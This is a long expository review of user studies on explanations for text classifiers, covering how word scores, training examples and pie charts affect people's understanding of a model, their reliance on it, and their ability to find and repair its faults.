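To find puzzling words, Qu and colleagues took the words with the 200 highest and 200 lowest weights in each of five product categories. BART scored how likely each word was to convey positive sentiment on its own. The researchers selected words with a positive weight and a score below 0.2, words with a negative weight and a score above 0.8, and words with either kind of weight and a score in between. They included a word only if removing it made the classifier significantly worse, so none of the weights was an accident of the training set.

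In the first part of the study, participants judged other words by intuition alone, to check that BART was a fair substitute for human readers. Five people judged each of 600 words, and their judgements correlated with BART's estimates at 0.91. Software could therefore flag many puzzling words before a user sees them. However, the sample deliberately ranged from obvious words to puzzling ones, and agreement on the obvious ones probably raised the correlation.

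In the second part, 50 people used each of five sets of tools and another 50 had no tools. Each person saw four puzzling words, two with positive weights and two with negative weights. For each word, they chose a sentiment on a slider and listed ways reviewers might use the word to express it. They then said whether an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence of that sentiment.

Without tools, participants judged the sentiment correctly 50% of the time. In 25% of cases, they judged it correctly and also answered that the system should use the word. Random guessing would produce the same two figures. The table compares each set of tools with no tools, where "higher" and "longer" mean a statistically significant difference (p < .05).

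| Tools | Correct sentiment | Correct sentiment, and would use the word | Share of listed uses that were valid | Time to judge sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | No clear change | Higher | Higher | Longer |
| Phrases | Higher | No clear change (p = .056) | Higher | Longer |
| Pie chart | Higher | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Reviews and pie chart | Higher | Higher | No clear change | Longer |
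| Phrases and pie chart | Higher | Higher | Higher | Longer |

Reviews alone helped people describe how customers use a word, but not decide which sentiment it predicts. They were also the only tool that significantly increased the total time people spent on each word. The pie chart helped people judge the sentiment, but did not make them significantly better at listing valid uses.

Only the phrases with the pie chart improved all three measures of understanding. Qu and colleagues recommend both combinations based on how many outcomes each improved. They compared each set of tools with no tools, not with the other sets, so the table doesn't show that adding the pie chart made reviews less useful for listing uses. The two groups may have differed only slightly.

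Both combinations also raised participants' ratings of how well they understood the system, how helpful the tools were, how usable the system was, and how much they trusted and agreed with it. The pie chart alone raised none of these ratings. Judging more words correctly can't fully explain the higher ratings, because the pie chart group had done so too. It may have contributed, though, because participants saw the system's judgements next to their own before rating it.

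No tool made people more confident in their answers, and average confidence stayed near the middle of the scale. None significantly changed the workload people reported either.

The pie chart result shows that people can give the right answer without knowing the reason for it. Qu and colleagues warn that people may be persuaded by numbers alone that a model is doing the right thing, without understanding why. In an exploratory analysis in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that some participants predicted an AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern behind them.

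### The ratio that balanced examples hide

The display always shows 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word, so these reviews can't show which label the word predicts. If "problems" occurs in 9,000 positive training reviews and 3,000 negative ones, a training review that contains it is three times as likely to be positive as negative, but the display still shows 25 of each. The reviews show how people use the word within each label, but readers need the pie chart to see how common each label is among reviews with the word.

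A random sample would preserve the ratio on average. About 37 or 38 of 50 reviews drawn from those 12,000 would be positive, and an even split would be very unlikely. Weaker associations are harder to see in a sample. If 55% of the reviews with a word were positive, a sample of 50 would show a tie or a negative majority more than a quarter of the time. Printing the full counts avoids this problem and leaves room for enough reviews of both kinds.

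Participants who saw only reviews or only phrases were less likely to choose either end of the slider. Qu and colleagues suggest that their judgements were more moderate because they saw equal or similar amounts of text for both labels. Balance can't fully explain why the reviews didn't improve sentiment judgements, because the phrases were also roughly balanced and did improve them. A phrase such as "no more problems" may be easier to interpret on its own than inside a long review.

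*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations to prevent wrong inferences of this kind. In Qu and colleagues' study, the pie chart corrects the impression that a word is equally common under both labels, and the reviews or phrases give a reason for the difference.

Even the exact ratio doesn't fully determine a word's weight, because logistic regression fits all the weights together. Suppose "problems" were equally common in positive and negative reviews, but nearly all the negative reviews containing it also contained "returned". A strong negative weight for "returned" could account for those complaints, leaving "problems" with a positive weight. The pie chart would show an even split, which wouldn't explain the positive weight.

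### What counted as a correct answer

Qu and colleagues counted a sentiment judgement as correct if it matched the classifier. That suits a test of whether people understand the classifier, but it doesn't show that the classifier is right to use the word. For example, "star" had a negative weight, and the mined phrases for it included "one star" and "half star". A reviewer who writes "one star" has practically stated the label. Someone could reasonably object that a sentiment classifier should rely on opinions instead of copied ratings, but Qu and colleagues would count an answer based on that objection as wrong.

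Participants judged whether the system should use a word, and the correct answer was always yes, although they didn't know this. A tool that merely made people more willing to accept any word would therefore have raised their scores. Including some words with no predictive value would have shown whether participants could tell them from predictive ones.

The measure of valid uses is also generous. A use counted as valid if it was relevant to product reviews, contained the word and fitted the sentiment the participant had chosen, even if that choice was wrong. Someone who judged "problems" to be negative and wrote "problems with the zipper" could get full credit. Participants who saw reviews or phrases could also copy from the screen. Of the 3,447 uses participants listed, 3,030 were concrete examples containing the word. In another 56, participants considered why a reviewer would mention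 something at all, as in "people don't tend to be happy if something just works".

The results apply to single words in linear classifiers. In a neural network, a word's score can vary between reviews, so one list of training phrases may not explain the score of "problems" in both "no problems" and "constant problems". Participants also knew which word they had to explain. In ordinary use, a reader would first have to notice that a word's score was puzzling.

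### How readers interpret highlighted words

Qu and colleagues argue that people left without an explanation will invent one. They cite *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, by Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, and say its participants made up incorrect reasons for randomly highlighted words. This somewhat overstates the study, in which participants rated importance and written comments were optional.

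Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences, with each word shaded in a random strength of red. Participants believed that the shading showed how important each word was to a sentiment classifier. They rated one word per sentence for its importance to the model, from 1 to 7, which produced 7,500 ratings.

Some comments fit Qu and colleagues' description. One participant rated "it" 7 in "Listened to my problem and took care of it", and reasoned that the AI must be judging "it" separately from the rest of the phrase. The score was random, so no such process existed. Another participant rated a full stop only 3, despite its red shading, because they couldn't see why it would matter.

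The ratings provide stronger evidence that people misread the scores. Colour strength had by far the largest effect, so participants mostly followed the display. But at the same colour strength, they rated words with strongly positive or negative meanings higher. Schuff and colleagues interpret this to mean that people were partly rating which words they would use themselves. A reader with this habit could underrate a neutral word such as "minutes" even when its score is high. The display showed importance but not direction, so the study can't establish whether people would also misread the positive sign on "problems".

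Word length affected ratings too. In the first English study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may occur because a longer word gets a larger block of colour. Length also affected ratings in a German study of fact checking with 25 participants, and in a second English study with 60 participants that used integrated gradients instead of random scores. A word's position in the sentence had a significant effect only in the German study (p = 0.79 in the first English study).

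In the second English study, Schuff and colleagues tested two other displays. Replacing the shading with bars, which give every word the same drawing area, removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to offset the expected errors removed a drift in the ratings over the session, but introduced a different distortion related to word length. Most of the other effects remained under both displays.

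## Whether explanations help people rely on a model or find its faults

A reader who understands why "problems" counts as praise still has to decide whether to accept the model's prediction. A study of appropriate reliance has to measure how often people accept right predictions separately from how often they reject wrong ones, because people's overall accuracy can rise just because they agree more often with a model that is usually right.

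### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested both kinds of explanation, though not on sentiment. Their participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The reviews covered 20 Chicago hotels; 800 came from TripAdvisor, and crowdworkers invented the other 800. A linear classifier that used single words as features labelled 87% of the test reviews correctly.

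Each condition had 80 crowdworkers, who labelled 20 reviews each. Some saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted in a single colour, so they could not tell from the highlighting whether a word counted towards genuine or fake. Others saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake review from the training data.

When workers did not see the model's prediction, highlighted words raised their accuracy slightly but significantly, while training reviews made no significant difference. Workers with training reviews also took the longest, at 14.4 minutes on average. Showing the prediction had a much larger effect:

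| What workers saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two training reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Both explanations seem to help, but mostly because workers agreed with the model more. Those who saw highlighted words followed its prediction on 78.7% of reviews. Following it at that rate regardless of whether it was right would have made them 71.2% accurate, close to the 72.5% they achieved. The reported agreement and accuracy imply that they accepted about 79% of its right predictions and about 74% of its wrong ones.

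Workers followed the model on 73.4% of reviews when they saw random highlights with its prediction, significantly more than when they saw the prediction alone. They also followed it more when told that it was 50% accurate, which is no better than chance. This second effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times".

No group came close to the model's 87%, so workers in every group would have done better on average by accepting all its predictions. A task like this can't show whether explanations help people overrule a model when they should.

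### The "Chicago" cue

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) used the same hotel reviews to test whether people could learn the model's cues beforehand. One cue was the word "Chicago", which the classifier associated with fake reviews because people who only imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. Highlighting the word doesn't convey this reason.

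The training consisted of written guidelines, ten training reviews with coloured words, or both. Participants guessed whether each training review was genuine, then saw the answer, the model's prediction and the colours. The researchers chose the ten reviews at random or with one of two algorithms, one of which repeated important words at intervals to help people remember them.

In the first experiment, 480 crowdworkers in six equal groups then labelled 20 new reviews without help. Accuracy after training was around 60%. Only the guidelines and the randomly chosen reviews produced a significant improvement over no training, and the reviews chosen by algorithms were no better than random ones. Still, about 74% of those who received training called it useful, rising to 90% in the group that had both guidelines and examples.

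Interviews with 16 students suggest why people learned so little from the examples. All 12 who saw training reviews were confused about why particular words counted, and they made up reasons to help them remember. Seven simply memorised words or matched patterns. One student recited that "Chicago is deceptive" but could find no "rhyme or reason" for the highlighted words.

A second experiment, with another 480 people, added help during the test. Accuracy rose to about 70% when two colours showed which label each word supported, but single-colour highlights had no significant effect. Adding the model's prediction to the two-colour highlights did not improve accuracy significantly, probably because the colours already revealed much of it. Of the 320 participants who saw two colours, 26 outscored the model on their 20 reviews, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment.

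The third experiment, again with 480 people, compared words from the linear classifier with words from BERT. BERT was more accurate (90.9% against 86.3%), but people did better with the linear classifier's words. A more accurate model can therefore be less helpful when people see only its highlighted words. Lai and colleagues did not measure how often people accepted wrong predictions, so these experiments do not show whether people relied on the models too much.

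### Highlighted words and sentiment

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) directly tested people's reliance on a sentiment classifier, using beer reviews and book reviews. They chose 50 reviews of each kind so that their RoBERTa classifier was right on 84%, about as often as unassisted people. Because the two were about equally accurate, a person working with the model could do better than either alone, which the researchers call complementary performance.

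The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers across these two tasks and a third that used law school admission questions, with about 100 per condition after filtering. Participants earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which gave them a reason not to copy the model. One group saw only the model's prediction and confidence. Other groups also saw words highlighted by LIME, either for the predicted label alone or for both labels in two colours.

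On beer reviews, workers were right 82% of the time without help, 89% when they saw the model's prediction and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the predicted label. People and the model together were more accurate than either alone, but adding the highlights made no significant difference on beer reviews (p = .24) or book reviews (p = .22).

Explanations could add little beyond the confidence score. The model made eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 predictions with the lowest confidence. Someone who accepted the other 25 beer predictions and judged the rest with an unassisted worker's accuracy would be right on 89% of reviews, the same as the confidence group. This comparison is rough because the low-confidence reviews may have been harder for people too.

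The averages also combine opposite effects. On beer reviews, compared with showing only the model's confidence, highlighting words for the predicted label made people more accurate when the model was right but less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the same highlighting improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes on books were obvious to people, who learned to trust it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants in the book task said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% in the beer task.

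This learning depended on participants finding out after every review whether they were right. Someone using a classifier at work would rarely get that feedback, so over-reliance could be worse in ordinary use.

The researchers also tried an adaptive display, which highlighted words for both labels when the model's confidence was low and for only the predicted label otherwise. It made people less likely to agree with low-confidence predictions but did not significantly improve accuracy. Replacing LIME's words with phrases a researcher had hand-picked didn't improve accuracy either, although more people found the explanations useful (53%, compared with 38% for LIME, on beer reviews). Poor attribution scores therefore can't be the only reason the explanations failed to improve accuracy.

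Bansal and colleagues left out training examples because they thought working out how each example relates to the text would take readers too much extra effort. Their results therefore don't show whether examples would have caused less over-reliance on sentiment.

### Nearest training examples against word scores

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of explanation on other tasks. Thirteen people guessed professions from online biographies, and another 13 guessed from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's predictions. Half of the predictions came with LIME scores and half with the two nearest training examples, each shown with its true label and the label the model gave it.

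The researchers deliberately included many errors, so the model was right on only 10 of each person's 16 cases. On biographies, participants were right 60.0% of the time alone, 64.4% with highlighted words and 71.2% with examples. The figures for income were 61.1%, 60.6% and 71.1%. Adding up the counts that Chen and colleagues report for each situation separates the model's right and wrong predictions:

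| Task and prediction | Correct alone | With feature scores | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, model right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
| Biographies, model wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |
| Income, model right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Income, model wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |

With feature scores, people were more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. With examples, they kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. For biographies, the loss with highlighted words was statistically significant (p < .01), as was the overall gain with examples (p = .04). The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and each figure for wrong predictions with an explanation is based on only 39 answers.

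No one saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so the study can't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the prediction. People might have copied just as many mistakes from the prediction alone.

Part of the examples' advantage came from showing where the model had failed before. In 10 of the 39 cases where the model misjudged a biography, it had also misclassified both neighbours. Participants answered 9 of those 10 correctly, but only 10 of the other 29. Mistakes on two similar texts are a good reason to doubt a prediction, but they don't explain how the model reached it.

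This warning may be rare in a sentiment classifier that fits nearly all its training sentences, because the model would classify almost all the neighbours correctly. Showing similar reviews kept out of training would give a more realistic picture of the model's mistakes, but it would no longer be a training-example explanation.

An earlier study by Wang and Yin, which Chen and colleagues discuss, found no evidence that examples led to better decisions than feature scores. It showed participants only examples that the model had classified correctly, one with the predicted label and one with a different label. Participants therefore never saw the model fail on a similar case, which may explain why the two studies' results differ.

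The benefit would also shrink if the model made errors at its usual rate. It was right on 75.4% of biographies it hadn't seen. If participants had faced that share of correct predictions and behaved as in the table, they would have been right about 76% of the time with examples and 73% with highlights. Examples would still help more than highlights, but people using them would be only about as accurate as the model alone.

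### When people overrule a prediction

Participants thought aloud while using the explanations, and the recordings suggest three reasons for overruling the model. Some people had a strong view of the answer. One rejected a prediction about a truck driver's income because they knew hauling goods could pay well. Others objected to something in the explanation, such as the weight given to a person's age. The third reason was a sign that the prediction was unreliable, such as the model getting both neighbours wrong.

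These reasons could also lead people to overrule a correct prediction. A few participants who had answered correctly on their own changed to a wrong answer after disagreeing with a detail in the feature scores.

Participants with weak views tended to defer to the model. In 10 cases, participants had judged a biography correctly on their own but gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction with highlighted words. In three of these cases they admitted they had little idea of the answer, and in another three they agreed with the explanation. In the other four they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but still accepted the prediction.

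An explanation's position may matter as much as its content. The highlights were on the biography itself, and one participant said the highlights made them "think less". The examples appeared separately, so people could read the biography and form a view first. A fairer comparison would place the word scores beside the text rather than on it.

Examples could also teach people what to look for. One participant correctly rejected the label "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did both of its neighbours, which described professors. People have less to learn from examples when judging sentiment, because most already recognise praise and complaints, though they may need help with reviews that use unfamiliar terms or irony.

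Participants' preferences were again a poor guide to which explanations made them more accurate. Eleven participants preferred feature scores, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature scores were more accurate with examples.

### Mixed results across tasks and expertise

The user studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed show a similar gap between impressions and performance. Explanations made people feel that they understood the models better, but had mixed effects on objective tests of understanding, on trust, and on how well people and models performed together. The surveyed papers cover many tasks and methods, so their disagreement doesn't mean that any one kind of explanation works unpredictably.

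These text studies provide little evidence on expertise. Lai and colleagues found no consistent differences by age, education or experience with reviews, and Bansal and colleagues did not examine expertise. Chen and colleagues expected examples to be most useful to people who know little about a task, and report that their five weakest participants improved from 43.8% alone to 52.5% with examples. This is weak support for that expectation, because people picked for low scores usually do better the second time anyway. Most of the 26 participants also had graduate degrees and often worked with machine learning.

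### Switching off a classifier's units

The second practical use of explanations is finding and repairing a model's faults. Rong and colleagues list 15 papers that measured whether people could detect undesired behaviour. Someone looking for a fault doesn't have to make a decision about each review, so they can take more time and examine the model as a whole.

*FIND* (2020) describes a way for people to repair a text classifier without relabelling its data. It shows each unit of the last hidden layer as a word cloud, made from phrases that activate the unit in the training texts. The repair works as follows:

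1. For each unit, people look at the word cloud and say which class its phrases suggest.
2. The developer compares their answers with the unit's output weights. A mismatch suggests a fault, as does a cloud whose phrases suggest no class at all.
3. The developer disables the faulty units by setting their connections to the output to zero.
4. The earlier layers stay fixed while the last layer trains again on the original data, with the disabled connections still at zero.

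With two labels, the repaired classifier's logit is

z = b + Σᵢ qᵢ wᵢ aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢ is its output weight, and qᵢ is 1 if the unit is enabled and 0 if it isn't. Suppose one unit responds to "dull" and another to "quentin", one of the names that Nguyen's film review classifier had learned to associate with praise. On a negative review, the first contributes −1.5 and the second +1.8. If b is 0, the logit is +0.3, which wrongly gives a positive label with a probability of 0.57. Disabling the second unit lowers the logit to −1.5 and the probability to 0.18, before any retraining.

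The explanation has a clear purpose in this procedure because people's answers directly change the model. Each unit needs only one judgement, no matter how many reviews the classifier later handles. But the repair is only as good as those judgements, and previous findings about sentiment suggest how they could go wrong.

A word cloud can make a working unit look faulty. Someone who saw only "go wrong" in the word cloud of a positive unit would probably disable it, although on Yelp the phrase mostly comes from "can't go wrong". Showing the full training sentences, and how many are positive and negative, would help prevent this mistake.

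The opposite error is to keep a faulty unit because its phrases seem to make sense. Even the top sentences for random directions in BERT usually seemed to make sense to Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators.

Disabling a unit might not remove the fault either. If "quentin" also activates a second unit, retraining the last layer on the same reviews can increase that unit's weight, because the name still predicts praise in the data. The developer can check for this by changing the name in new reviews and seeing whether the predictions change.

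Accuracy on reviews from the same source is a poor test of the repair, because the name would be just as useful a shortcut there and a successful repair could even lower accuracy. A better test would use reviews from another source, where the name has no connection with praise.

### Faults that nobody expects

People are more likely to recognise a fault if they already know what the model should ignore. Bansal and colleagues describe a medical model that associated a history of asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors could see the fault from the explanation because they knew asthma doesn't protect people. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the participants who discounted predictions when gender had a high weight were mainly people with machine learning experience who expected this kind of bias.

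The "Chicago" cue is harder to recognise as a fault. It is useful for the hotels in that dataset, but Lai and colleagues point out that a reviewer of a New York hotel might mention Chicago as a specific comparison, which would suggest a genuine review. To notice the fault, a reader has to know that every training review is about a Chicago hotel. Highlighting the word doesn't show this, and a list of similar training reviews shows it only if the reader notices that they all concern the same city.

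Participants in that study treated "Chicago" as a rule to learn. Their task was to detect fake reviews, not to look for faults in the classifier, so this wasn't a failure on their part. But it shows that people can see a questionable cue repeatedly and simply adopt it.

Other cues aren't tied to any particular word. If most negative reviews in a training set are long, a neural classifier could learn to associate length with negative sentiment. Word scores would spread the effect over many ordinary words, and a reader might not notice that the influential training reviews were all long. A developer who already suspects this can add neutral sentences to a review and see whether the prediction changes, but neither display would prompt anyone else to try that test.
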